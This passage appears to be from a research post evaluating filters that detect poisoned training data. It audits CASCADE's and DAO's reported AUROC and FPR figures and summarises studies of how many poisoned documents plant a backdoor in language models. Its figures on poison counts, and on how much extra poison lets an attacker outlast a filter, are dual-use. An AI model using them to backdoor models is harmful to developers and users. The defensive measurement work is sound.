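Some of the figures also match those in an earlier paper. Huang and colleagues tested DAO with the ViT-B-16 image encoder at a poison rate of 0.1%, and reported AUROCs of 95.27% for the patch trigger and 84.50% for the Blended trigger. The two impossible pairs contain the same digits, though Chen and colleagues say they used a ResNet-50 encoder and a poison rate of 0.5%, and reran the rival filters under the same settings. DAO's AUROCs for WaNet and SIG also match the earlier ViT-B-16 results.

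Seven of the eight FPR@100%TPR figures that the CASCADE paper gives for ABL and SafeCLIP match the ResNet-50 results that Huang and colleagues reported for the same four attacks at a TPR of 95%. For BadNets, for example, both papers give 99.48% for ABL and 52.62% for SafeCLIP. Both papers also include a clean-label attack, but their figures for it do not match. The CASCADE paper does not explain the matches, and their cause is not clear from the numbers alone.

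The more general bound makes it possible to check the earlier paper as well. At a TPR of 95%, it becomes

0.95 × (1 − FPR) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − 0.05 × FPR.

The two DAO results on ViT-B-16 pass. Their FPRs at 95% TPR were 30.33% and 71.68%, which are compatible with the AUROCs of 95.27% and 84.50%. Of the 144 pairs of figures in the paper's CC3M tables, 142 pass. The other two are both for iForest on the attack that targets one chosen image:

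| Encoder | Reported AUROC | Reported FPR at 95% TPR | Possible AUROC at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.9995 | 9.46% | 0.860–0.995 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.8188 | 0.05% | 0.950–1.000 |

The first AUROC is too high for its FPR and the second is too low. These errors don't affect the paper's main conclusions, which concern other detectors, but they show that the problem occurs in more than one paper.

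Similar checks exist for other measures. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, point out that typographical errors or undisclosed ways of splitting and combining the test data can make published scores unreliable. If the numbers of positive and negative examples are known, most scores can take only certain values, and the value of one restricts the others.

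*mlscorecheck* (2023) describes a software package that runs such tests. In its example, a paper reports an accuracy of 0.8464, a TPR of 0.81 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and TPR) of 0.4894 on a test set of 100 positives and 1,000 negatives. A TPR of 0.81 means 81 true positives and 19 false negatives. The F1 score then implies 150 false positives, because 2 × 81 ÷ (2 × 81 + 150 + 19) is 0.4894. That leaves 850 true negatives, so the accuracy is 931/1,100, or 0.8464, as reported. An accuracy of 0.8564 would have been inconsistent with the other two scores.

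The check on AUROC and FPR@100%TPR is simpler because it needs no counts. A reader adds the two as fractions, and if the total is clearly below 1, something is wrong. Passing is only weak evidence that the figures are right, since an AUROC of 0.99 passes with any FPR@100%TPR above 1%.

### When an attack worsens both numbers

The three attacks that Chen and colleagues designed to evade CASCADE worsened both numbers, but not in the same proportion.

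| Attack | AUROC | 1 − AUROC | FPR@100%TPR | f ÷ (1 − AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks (average) | 0.9867 | 1.33% | 5.79% | 4.4 |
| Adaptive trigger | 0.9577 | 4.23% | 8.76% | 2.1 |
| Adaptive trigger, paraphrased captions | 0.9475 | 5.25% | 10.99% | 2.1 |
| Adaptive trigger, new descriptions | 0.9385 | 6.15% | 11.38% | 1.9 |

The average share of clean pairs that outrank a poison, which equals 1 − AUROC, rises more than fourfold, from 1.33% to 6.15%, although AUROC seems to change much less than FPR@100%TPR. When AUROC is close to 1, its distance from 1 is easier to interpret than AUROC itself.

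The ratio falls because the share of clean pairs that outrank the typical poison grew by a larger factor than the share that outrank the lowest-ranked poison. If these shares were spread evenly from zero to f across the poisons, the ratio would be 2, close to what the adaptive attacks produced. This suggests that many poisons overlap with clean pairs, not just a few, though other distributions could give the same ratio.

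The first row is harder to interpret because it averages very different results. On seven of the ordinary attacks, CASCADE had an AUROC of 0.9999 and an FPR@100%TPR of 3% to 4%. The ratio was therefore in the hundreds, which means only a few poisons can have ranked that low. The ratio was only 2.1 on LC and 2.4 on BadCLIP. These two attacks account for nearly all of the 1.33%, and the adaptive attacks look much more like them than like the other seven.

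### What one number implies about the other

If a paper reports only AUROC, readers can still calculate a minimum for FPR@100%TPR. For instance, ABL's average AUROC of 0.5811 means its average FPR@100%TPR is at least 41.9%. The maximum depends on the number of poisons and is often useless for a large dataset. The ranges below ignore ties.

| AUROC | FPR@100%TPR with 100 poisons | FPR@100%TPR with 2,500 poisons | FPR at 95% TPR, any number of poisons |
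|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5–100% | 5–100% | up to 100% |
| 0.99 | 1–100% | 1–100% | up to 20% |
| 0.999 | 0.1–10% | 0.1–100% | up to 2% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01–1% | 0.01–25% | up to 0.2% |

With 2,500 poisons, a filter can have an AUROC as high as 0.9996 and still have an FPR@100%TPR of 100%. Adding poisons from the same score distribution tends to raise FPR@100%TPR, while AUROC stays about the same.

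AUROC is much more informative about the FPR at 95% TPR than about the FPR at full recall. At least 5% of the poisons rank at or below the threshold for 95% TPR, and the clean examples flagged at that threshold outrank each of them. These poisons therefore add at least 0.05 × FPR to 1 − AUROC, which is the average share of clean examples that outrank a poison, so the FPR can't exceed 20 × (1 − AUROC).

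Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9986 for SLOF on the patch attack with ResNet-50. This guarantees an FPR of at most 2.8% at 95% TPR, and they measured 0.25%. But with about 230 poisons, the same AUROC would allow an FPR as high as 32% at 100% TPR. A high AUROC can therefore show that a filter catches most of the poison with few false positives, without showing that it can catch all of it with few false positives.

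In the other direction, a low FPR@100%TPR guarantees a high AUROC. If FPR@100%TPR is 5%, for example, AUROC is at least 0.95. A high FPR@100%TPR constrains AUROC very little. With 100 poisons and an FPR@100%TPR of 50%, AUROC could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.995.

An AUROC of exactly 1 means an FPR@100%TPR of zero, but a reported AUROC of 100.00% may be rounded up. For example, k-dist scored 100.00% on the patch attack at a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 2,300 poisons. A true AUROC of 99.995% would round to the same figure, and the lowest-scoring poison could then rank below 11.5% of the clean images, giving an FPR@100%TPR of 11.5%.

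## What a missed poison and a discarded clean example cost

If a backdoor needs hundreds of poisons, a filter that misses ten still stops the attack, and discarding more clean data to catch those ten would be wasteful. A defender who insists on full recall would count even one miss as a failure. The choice between 99% and 100% recall depends on how many poisons an attack needs and how much the clean data is worth.

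### How many poisons a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 or 500 at every model size.

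The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't protect them from poisoning. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned existing models, where the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisons rather than their share of the data.

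A filter's TPR alone can't show whether the filter stopped an attack, because it measures the share of poisoned documents caught, not the number left. In these experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few for an attack to work, but 500 were enough. A mediocre TPR of 60% leaves 100 documents if the attacker plants 250, while an excellent TPR of 99% leaves 500 if the attacker plants 50,000.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested how many poisons it takes to install a backdoor during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisons and 795 to 3,181 clean examples, and counted a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisons installed one, and installation became common from about 1,000. The share of poison in the data made no consistent difference, and 750 poisons could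 fail even when they were 49% of the data.

The threshold isn't sharp. Near it, four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples, differing only in their random seed, had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The 90% standard also hides partial failures, such as a backdoor that works 23% of the time, which a defender would still want to prevent.

Attacks on other systems need far fewer poisons. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, planted 5,407 poisons in a set of one-second recordings of spoken commands. They then used the true labels to remove all but a chosen number of poisons and retrained the classifier. Leaving in a few dozen was enough to raise the attack success rate (ASR) sharply.

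Their own filter groups similar recordings and discards those whose label is in the minority in their group. They tried one round of grouping, two rounds, and two rounds followed by removing only recordings with the most suspicious label:

| Filter | Poisons missed (approx.) | Clean data removed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,407 | 0% | 99.75% |
| Perfect | 0 | 0% | 0.25% |
| One round | 23 | 7.42% | 1.72% |
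| Two rounds | 15 | 5.50% | 0.25% |
| Two rounds, one label | 15 | 0.26% | 5.15% |

An ASR of 0.25% is one test recording out of about 400, so two rounds did as well as a perfect filter. The last row has the same number of missed poisons but an ASR of 5.15%. The difference was larger when Thebaud and colleagues changed the attacker's target word. The filter missed about 11 poisons, and the ASR was 7.6% with the full version and 36% with the one-label version. The 36% is less certain because the table gives a single poison-removal figure for both versions, but it suggests that about a dozen missed poisons can be dangerous.

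### Where a single poison matters

None of these experiments showed that one poison in the training set can plant a backdoor, but one poison can do great damage in the base set, the small set of examples that many defences rely on and the defender trusts to be clean. *Meta-Sift* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the base set contains poisons. One detector caught 99.95% of the poisons when all 100 images in its base set were clean, but only 3.11%, far worse than guessing, when one of the 100 was a poison.

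Other defences failed more gradually. One method for removing backdoors from trained models reduced the attack success rate to 12.58% with a clean base set of 1,000 images, but only to 81.82% when eight of those images were poisoned.

A defender who plans to draw a base set from the data the filter keeps has a reason to want full recall, because a missed poison could end up in that set. The risk depends on how much poison the filter leaves. If the filter has a TPR of 99% and discards little clean data, a random base set of 100 examples has about a 0.5% chance of containing a poison when the original poison rate is 0.5%, and about a 10% chance when the original rate is 10%. But the defender could avoid most of this risk by choosing the base set from the least suspicious examples, without discarding any more of the training data.

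### What CASCADE missed

Chen and colleagues report a TPR at the main poison rate for five attacks. At its working threshold, CASCADE missed some poison on four of them, and DAO missed more. The table combines the team's detection and retraining results, and its counts assume that the team poisoned 0.5% of all of CC3M, or about 16,500 pairs.

| Attack | ASR, no filter | CASCADE TPR | Missed | ASR | DAO TPR | Missed | ASR |
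|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0 | 0.00% | 98.16% | 300 | 0.00% |
| Blended | 100.00% | 98.96% | 170 | 0.00% | 96.47% | 580 | 0.60% |
| Trojan | 93.11% | 99.08% | 150 | 0.00% | 96.15% | 640 | 1.62% |
| ISSBA | 50.28% | 98.23% | 290 | 0.00% | 94.07% | 980 | 10.15% |
| WaNet | 99.35% | 98.27% | 290 | 0.00% | 96.44% | 590 | 0.50% |

About 290 surviving ISSBA poisons had no measurable effect, but this evidence is limited because ISSBA reached an attack success rate (ASR) of only 50% with all 16,500 poisons in place. WaNet is a better test because it worked almost every time without a filter. With about 290 surviving poisons, its ASR was zero.

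The DAO columns suggest that on ISSBA the harm begins somewhere between about 290 surviving poisons, where the ASR was zero, and about 980, where it was 10%. If Chen and colleagues used the common subset of 500,000 pairs instead, those counts would be about 45 and 150. DAO's figures need some caution, since its TPR on BadNets is exactly 98.16% at all four poison rates in the paper, which is unlikely for real measurements.

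The 290 missed poisons might do more harm to CLIP in longer or more aggressive training. Huang and colleagues planted about 230 poisons and got an attack success rate of 100%. They trained from scratch, with a learning rate a thousand times higher than in the CASCADE experiments, and their models had a clean accuracy of about 17%. The models in the CASCADE paper had a clean accuracy near 60%, so Chen and colleagues probably started from a pretrained model and fine-tuned it lightly.

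Missed poisons can also be more harmful if the attacker designs them to get past the filter. The three adaptive attacks described earlier still had an ASR of 8.5–11.0% after CASCADE's filtering, down from 79–90%. The paper doesn't report how many of those poisons CASCADE missed.

### The attacker can submit more

A filter that leaves too few poisons for one attack may leave enough for a larger one. If a filter removes a share p of the poisons, an attacker can still get the same number through by submitting

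1 ÷ (1 − p)

times as many. Here p is the TPR, and the multiplier measures how much more poison the attacker has to supply because of the filter.

| TPR | Multiplier | Poisons submitted for 250 to survive | Poisons submitted for 750 to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 98.23% (CASCADE on ISSBA) | 56 | 14,100 | 42,400 |
| 99% | 100 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 250,000 | 750,000 |

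Measured this way, small gains near full recall are valuable. The attacker needs 11% more poison if the TPR rises from 90% to 91%, twice as much if it rises from 98% to 99%, and ten times as much if it rises from 99% to 99.9%. This supports part of the case for FPR@100%TPR, because a filter's performance on the last 1% of poisons can matter more than on the previous 9%.

Whether a multiplier of 100 is enough depends on how much the attacker can submit. Poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. An attacker who submitted 25,000 such documents would supply only about 0.016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, which may be feasible for someone who can publish freely on the web. In fine-tuning, 75,000 poisons would be more than ten times the size of the largest dataset that Pallakonda and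 colleagues used, so they would not fit in a dataset of that size.

At a TPR of exactly 100%, the formula divides by zero, which means that no amount of extra poison would help the attacker. No test can show that a filter is this good, because a new poison could score lower than every poison in the test. If the test has M poisons and the new one comes from the same source, the chance of this is 1/(M + 1). The expected miss rate at the threshold for FPR@100%TPR is therefore about 1% after a test with 100 poisons and 0.04% after one with 2,500, which correspond to multipliers of about 100 and 2,500. A filter with 100% recall in a small test may have no better than 99% recall in use.

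The formula also assumes that the filter catches the same share of a larger attack, but that share can rise or fall. Li and colleagues found that TraceGuard caught none of the poison from the BadCLIP++ attack at any of the four nonzero poison rates they tested below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time, so a small attack has an advantage against that filter. An attacker who finds poisons that the filter scores as clean also doesn't need to submit extra examples to make up for those it catches.

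### What discarded clean data costs

Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of CC3M that DAO scored as most suspicious, about 230,000 pairs, and retrained CLIP from scratch. They had planted at most about 2,300 poisons, so at least 99% of the removed pairs were clean.

| Attack | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 17.0% | 16.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean label | 17.1% | 16.7% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
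| Nashville photo filter | 16.7% | 16.1% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| WaNet | 16.2% | 16.7% | 83.8% | 0.5% |
| Several triggers and targets | 16.2% | 16.4% | 74.7% | 15.0% |

Clean accuracy fell by an average of only 0.26 points across the nine attacks they tried, and it rose on four of them. Removing 1% of the data stopped the patch-trigger attack. They write that removing 5% is enough for the other triggers, though in their table two attacks partly survived the removal of 10%.

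Discarding clean data did little harm here, partly because much of it was bad. Some images in CC3M show only a notice that the original is no longer available, paired with the missing picture's caption. Huang and colleagues also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. A trigger they reconstructed from these pictures made the model give that caption to 92% of test images, so the pictures had apparently created a backdoor by accident. An evaluation that labels only deliberate poisons would count each discarded cake picture as a false positive, although the model is better off without it.

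The loss was larger on one other test, in which Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations for seven image datasets. For most attacks, removing 10% of CC3M changed the average accuracy by less than a point, but for an attack with three triggers and one target, accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.2%. They don't report repeated runs, so the drop could be chance or a real loss that the main test missed.

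CASCADE's results show how expensive lost data can become. These are averages over nine attacks:

| Training data | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 59.69% | not applicable |
| Poisoned data, no filter | 58.90% | 80.37% |
| Pairs kept by both stages of CASCADE | 58.17% | 0.12% |
| Pairs accepted by the first stage alone | 30.15% | 14.00% |

The full filter lowered CA by about 1.5 points compared with clean training. Training only on the pairs that the first stage accepted as clean lowered it by nearly 30 points. Chen and colleagues explain that this stage keeps only a limited number of clean pairs, and that the second stage recovers many of the others. Discarding so many pairs still didn't prevent every attack, since discarding data helps only if it removes the poison. With the first stage alone, the ASR was zero on seven attacks, but 37% on LC and 89% on BadCLIP.

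The 1.5-point figure is rough. Another table in the paper reports results for what appears to be the same version of CASCADE, and its clean accuracies differ from those in the main table by 0.3 to 0.8 points. On WaNet, the filtered model beats the one trained on clean data. The main table's losses on BadNets, Trojan, ISSBA and WaNet are all under 0.8 points and could be noise, but the 4.6-point loss on LC is too large for that.

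The measured loss in accuracy also depends on which model is used for comparison. On six other image datasets, average accuracy was 66.1% with CASCADE and 72.0% for a model labelled only "CLIP". If that is the original pretrained model, some of the gap may come from the extra training on CC3M rather than from the filter. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue in *TARE* that researchers should apply the same defence to a never-poisoned model trained in the same way and measure how much accuracy it loses. They tested eight defences, most of which repair a trained model instead of filtering its data. Seven lowered the never-poisoned model's CA by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined the model.

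The equivalent for a filter is to run it on unpoisoned data and train on what it keeps. Thebaud and colleagues did this with their speech commands. The full version of the filter removed 5.45% of the clean data, and CA fell from 94.56% to 93.76%. The one-label version removed 1.39%, and CA hardly changed.

The harm from a false positive depends on how many clean examples the filter has already discarded. Losing the first few percent may do almost no harm, especially if they are mostly junk, but losing most of the data can halve a model's accuracy. Catching every poison can mean discarding far more than a few percent. To catch every poison from an attack called TokenSwap, which made up 25% of the data, TraceGuard removed half of the dataset, including a third of the clean examples.

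### Choosing between 99% and 100% recall

The two kinds of cost can go into one formula:

expected cost = q × P(s) × L + C(FPR).

Here q is the probability that someone has attacked the data, and s is the number of poisons the filter misses, which is (1 − TPR) times the number planted. P(s) is the chance that s poisons create a working backdoor, L is the loss if they do, and C(FPR) is the cost of discarding a fraction FPR of the clean data. The defender incurs this last cost whether or not there was an attack.

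Suppose a developer filters a large set of documents with a filter that has an FPR of 2% at 99% TPR and 6% at 100% TPR. The dollar amounts in this example are invented, but the chances of a backdoor roughly follow the results of Souly and colleagues. Each 1% of the clean data lost costs $10,000, a backdoor would cost $10 million, and the probability of an attack is 1%.

| | Attacker plants 2,500 | Attacker plants 50,000 |
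|---|---|---|
| Poisons missed at 99% TPR | 25 | 500 |
| Chance that they plant a backdoor | 1% | 100% |
| Expected loss from the backdoor | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Clean data lost at 99% TPR | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total at 99% TPR** | **$21,000** | **$120,000** |
| **Total at 100% TPR** | **$60,000** | **$60,000** |

Against the smaller attack, 99% recall is better by $39,000, because catching the last 25 poisons would cost $40,000 in clean data and prevent an expected loss of only $1,000. Against the larger attack, 100% recall is better by $60,000. The lowest-scoring of 50,000 poisons would probably score lower than the lowest of 2,500, so the FPR at full recall might be higher than 6%, but full recall would still be better at any FPR below 12%.

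At these prices, full recall is worth it whenever the missed poisons have more than a 40% chance of planting a backdoor. This threshold falls if clean data is cheaper. At $200 for each 1% of clean data discarded, which might be realistic for a web dataset full of junk, full recall is cheaper even against the smaller attack, at $1,200 compared with $1,400 for 99% recall.

A real defender doesn't know how many poisons the attacker planted, but may be able to limit the number. Suppose the defender accepts no more than 10,000 documents from any one source and uses a filter with 99% recall. An attacker who controls one source could get about 100 poisons through. In the pretraining experiments, attacks with 100 poisons failed. An attacker who controls five sources could get about 500 through.

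## Comparing filters across datasets

To estimate these costs, a developer usually has to use a filter's error rates from someone else's test, on different data and poisons. FPR@100%TPR transfers especially poorly because it changes with the number of poisons in the test, even when the filter and the attack stay the same.

### The number of poisons in the test

FPR@100%TPR depends on the lowest-scoring poison, and the lowest of 10,000 scores is usually lower than the lowest of 100. To see how large the effect can be, suppose that clean scores and poison scores both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the average poison scores d standard deviations above the average clean example. Then

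AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a d of 3.29.

If the test has M poisons, the chance that all of them score above some point is the chance for one poison raised to the power M. Setting this to one half gives the median position of the lowest poison, and the share of clean examples above that position is

median FPR@100%TPR = Φ(−d − Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.5^(1/M))),

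where Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position. With 25 poisons, 1 − 0.5^(1/25) is 2.7%, so the lowest poison typically sits 1.92 standard deviations below the poison average. That is still 1.37 standard deviations above the clean average, and 8.6% of clean examples score higher.

| Poisons in the test | Median FPR@100%TPR | Range in nine tests out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9% | 2–34% |
| 250 | 30% | 15–60% |
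| 2,500 | 56% | 40–79% |
| 16,500 | 74% | 61–89% |

Every row describes the same filter, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its FPR at 95% TPR is about 5% regardless of the number of poisons, apart from chance variation. A worse filter can easily look better on FPR@100%TPR if it is tested on fewer poisons. A filter with an AUROC of 0.97 has a median FPR@100%TPR of 23% with 25 poisons, compared with 30% for the better filter with 250.

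Real scores needn't be normal, but the formula does reasonably well on CLIPScore. Chen and colleagues report that CLIPScore has an AUROC above 0.99 on seven attacks. From those AUROCs, the formula predicts an FPR@100%TPR of 35–53% with 2,500 poisons and 54–71% with 16,500. The measured rates were 29–56%. The smaller count fits better, which is weak evidence that the team scored only a subset of CC3M. If a filter's poison scores never fell below some limit, extra poisons would soon stop raising its FPR@100%TPR.

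Subsampling puts tests of different sizes on the same footing. The researcher draws the same number of poisons at random from each test, calculates FPR@100%TPR for the draw, and repeats this many times. In the 14-example set from the first section, the shares of clean examples that outrank the four poisons are 0%, 0%, 10% and 40%. Here is the average FPR@100%TPR over all possible draws:

| Poisons drawn | Average FPR@100%TPR |
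|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 23.3% |
| 3 | 32.5% |
| 4 | 40% |

The first row equals one minus AUROC. Subsampling only works downwards, so a test with 25 poisons can't show what would happen with 250.

It also corrects only for the number of poisons, but many filters give different scores when the dataset contains more poison. The detectors that Huang and colleagues favour compare each image with a random batch of 2,048. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a batch contains about two poisons, but at 10% it contains about 205, so a poison's 16 nearest neighbours may all be poisons too. CASCADE's AUROC on seven of eight attacks also fell, from 0.9999 at a poison rate of 2% to between 0.967 and 0.976 at 10%. (The figures for BadNets and mmPoison are identical at all five reported poison rates, so they may not be separate results.) To compare filters at a lower poison rate, researchers have to plant less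 poison and score the data again.

### The clean data

An FPR is an average over a particular collection of clean examples, and a filter may flag more examples in some collections than in others. TraceGuard removed more of an unpoisoned dataset when the data came from mixed sources, probably because it judges each example against the rest of the dataset. One of its six features is how often the most common phrase in an example's text appears elsewhere, because attackers tend to repeat a target phrase. Another is whether images that look alike have similar captions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary captions also repeat common objects and templates. If one source uses stock phrases and another doesn't, mixing them could make the first source's clean examples stand out.

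In the headline result, which averages 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. On TokenSwap, it discarded a third of the clean data, six times what a developer would expect from the average.

Changing the dataset can even reverse the order of two filters. Huang and colleagues repeated most of their tests on CC12M, a larger set of captioned images from the web. For the clean-label attack, with the same encoder design and the same poison rate of 0.07%, these were the AUROCs in percent:

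| Filter | CC3M | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 48.68 | 78.29 |
| LID | 88.23 | 65.12 |
| iForest | 94.01 | 86.72 |
| k-dist | 96.75 | 87.86 |
| SLOF | 97.10 | 89.73 |

LID is far better than CD on CC3M but clearly worse on CC12M. SLOF ranks first on both datasets, but the average share of clean images that outrank a poison rises from 2.9% on CC3M to 10.3% on CC12M. On the patch attack, SLOF's AUROC hardly changes, at 99.86 on CC3M and 99.50 on CC12M. The detectors used representations from a model trained on each dataset, so the models differed as well as the clean images.

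Even two copies of CC3M can differ, because some of its images have gone offline. Huang and colleagues expect this to change clean accuracy but not detection results. That seems reasonable for AUROC, but it is less safe for very low FPRs, where a few hundred junk images can noticeably change the rate. For example, SLOF's FPR at 95% TPR on the Blended attack was 0.03%, or roughly 700 of 2.3 million images.

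### False positives that might be poison

The labels can be debatable too. The 798 birthday-cake pictures in CC3M count as clean, although they seem to have created an accidental backdoor.

The evidence that they did is fairly good. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from their own model, and they also found one that worked on 99% of test images for a public model that someone else had trained on CC12M. A search like this might find a trigger for any caption, so they also tried "a photo of great white shark" on their own model. The two patterns this produced worked only 45% and 13% of the time, compared with 92% for the cake pattern. The comparison isn't perfect, because the cake search started from a picture of a cake and the shark searches started from random noise.

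Relabelling the cake pictures as poison would barely change the FPR at a fixed threshold, since they make up only 0.035% of the images. It could change the TPR and FPR@100%TPR a lot. The patch attack used only about 230 planted poisons, so more than three-quarters of the positive class would be cake pictures, and the lowest-scoring positive, which sets the threshold for FPR@100%TPR, might well be one of them. It is better to keep the planted poisons as the positive class and report separately how many suspicious but unplanted examples the filter removed.

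### How researchers build the test pool

Researchers often test a filter on part of the training set, and how they choose that part changes the results. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) describe this choice unusually clearly. They attack spiking neural networks, which process brief signals spread over time. The training data come from cameras that record each change in brightness at a pixel as a separate event. The attacker changes the timing of the events in some recordings of the target class, but not the label or the number of events at each pixel.

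On N-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they poisoned 592 of the 5,923 recordings in the target class (10%). To test two of the filters, they kept all 592 poisons but only 3,000 clean recordings from that class. The same attack therefore has three poison rates, depending on which recordings are counted. The last column gives the precision of a filter with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 1%.

| Data counted | Poisons | Clean examples | Poison rate | Precision |
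|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool given to the filters | 592 | 3,000 | 16.5% | 95% |
| Target class | 592 | 5,331 | 10.0% | 92% |
| Whole training set | 592 | 59,408 | 1.0% | 50% |

The last row is the most realistic because a real defender doesn't know the target class and would have to filter all ten. It is based on the assumption that the FPR is the same in the other nine classes, which can't be checked with the pool.

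Capping the clean examples can also change the FPR. The Spectral Signatures filter finds the direction in which the examples' internal representations vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Its standard rule is to remove 1.5 times as many examples as there are poisons, here 888. If it catches all 592 poisons, it also removes 296 clean recordings, which is an FPR of 9.9% with 3,000 clean recordings and 5.6% with 5,331. The cap may also make the poisons easier to find, because they make up a larger share of the data and so have more influence on the direction of greatest variation.

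Riaño and colleagues report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, which takes at least 100 clean examples to measure. In their DVS-Gesture test, the target class has 97 recordings, of which they poisoned 48. With only 49 clean recordings left, one false positive gives an FPR of about 2%, so the TPR at 1% FPR is the TPR with no false positives.

When they built the pool, they applied random alterations, known as augmentation, to the clean recordings but not to the poisoned ones, so a filter could have scored well by detecting the augmentation instead of the attack. To check for this, they tested whether Spectral Signatures could separate augmented clean recordings from unaltered clean ones. In the two cases where the filter had detected the attack, its AUROC on this task was 0.50 and 0.48, no better than chance. Its AUROC for detecting the attack stayed at 1.00 when they augmented both the clean and the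 poisoned recordings, so it had detected the attack rather than the augmentation.

In this check, the AUROC of Spectral Signatures ranged from 0.26 to 1.00 across six combinations of three datasets and two types of network. The average was 0.73, which does not describe any of the six cases well.

### Different recall levels

An FPR at 95% TPR is not comparable with an FPR at 100% TPR. In the normal example with 16,500 poisons, the FPR is 5% at 95% TPR and typically 74% at 100% TPR. Papers often shorten both to "FPR", so the TPR can get lost when somebody copies a figure into a new table.

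The matching ABL and SafeCLIP figures mentioned earlier show why this needs checking. The columns for Chen and colleagues give what their table labels FPR@100%TPR, while those for Huang and colleagues give the FPR at 95% TPR. Both teams used a ResNet-50 encoder. Chen and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the data for every attack, and the last column gives Huang and colleagues' poison rate.

| Attack | ABL, Chen | ABL, Huang | SafeCLIP, Chen | SafeCLIP, Huang | Poison rate, Huang |
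|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.48% | 99.48% | 52.62% | 52.62% | 0.01% |
| Blended | 90.01% | 90.01% | 74.06% | 74.06% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 89.78% | 89.78% | 46.54% | 46.54% | 0.1% |
| SIG | 92.60% | 92.01% | 49.23% | 49.23% | 0.1% |

The poison rates differ in all seven of the identical pairs. Six of the eight AUROCs for the same filters and attacks also match. The rates for DAO do not match. On BadNets, for example, they are 2.06% and 0.28%.

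The recall level of the ABL and SafeCLIP figures is uncertain until someone explains the matches. CASCADE leads those two filters either way, because the FPR at full recall can't be lower than the FPR at 95% TPR within one experiment. If the figures describe 95% TPR, the correct figures at full recall would be at least as high. The uncertainty matters more to anyone who compares a new filter with SafeCLIP using 52.62% as SafeCLIP's FPR at full recall.

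### CASCADE on three other datasets

Chen and colleagues also ran CASCADE on three other image-text datasets, MSCOCO, Visual Genome and Flickr-PASCAL. They tested eight of the nine attacks, leaving out LC, one of the two hardest on CC3M. A fair comparison also excludes LC from the CC3M average, which raises that average from 0.987 to 0.992.

| Dataset | Average AUROC, eight attacks | Lowest AUROC | Average share of clean pairs that outrank a poison |
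|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 0.992 | 0.936 (BadCLIP) | 0.8% |
| Visual Genome | 0.984 | 0.977 (mmPoison) | 1.6% |
| MSCOCO | 0.983 | 0.973 (BadCLIP) | 1.7% |
| Flickr-PASCAL | 0.970 | 0.955 (mmPoison) | 3.0% |

CASCADE ranks poisons well on all four datasets, but less well on the other three than on CC3M, where its scores are nearly perfect. For the BadNets attack, the share of clean pairs that outrank a poison is about 0.01% on CC3M and at least 1.5% on each of the others.

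Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores on Flickr-PASCAL to its small size, narrow content and loosely matching captions. CASCADE's captioning model was also trained on MSCOCO, which may give it an advantage on that dataset. That can't be the whole explanation, because CASCADE does best on CC3M.

The table includes no other filter, so it doesn't show whether CASCADE is better than other filters on the three datasets. It also doesn't show how much clean data a defender would lose at full recall, because AUROC gives only a minimum for FPR@100%TPR. On Flickr-PASCAL, that minimum is 4.5% for mmPoison and 3.7% for SIG. The measured rates on CC3M were 3.77% and 3.22%, so CASCADE must be worse at full recall on Flickr-PASCAL than on CC3M for those two attacks. For the other six, the FPR could be higher or lower than on CC3M.

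Even the choice of target word can affect a comparison. When Chen and colleagues changed the target on CC3M from "banana" to "volcano", CASCADE's AUROC on BadCLIP rose from 0.936 to 0.993, which means the share of clean pairs that outrank a poison fell from 6.4% to 0.7%. If they had tested only "volcano", BadCLIP would not have been listed among the hard attacks. They conclude that CASCADE is insensitive to the target, which is true of the other five attacks they tried but not of BadCLIP.

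### What zero misses can prove

If a filter with a fixed threshold has a true miss rate of p, the chance that it catches all M poisons in a test is (1 − p)^M. The highest p for which this chance is at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/M) ≈ 3 ÷ M.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Poisons caught, with none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
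|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
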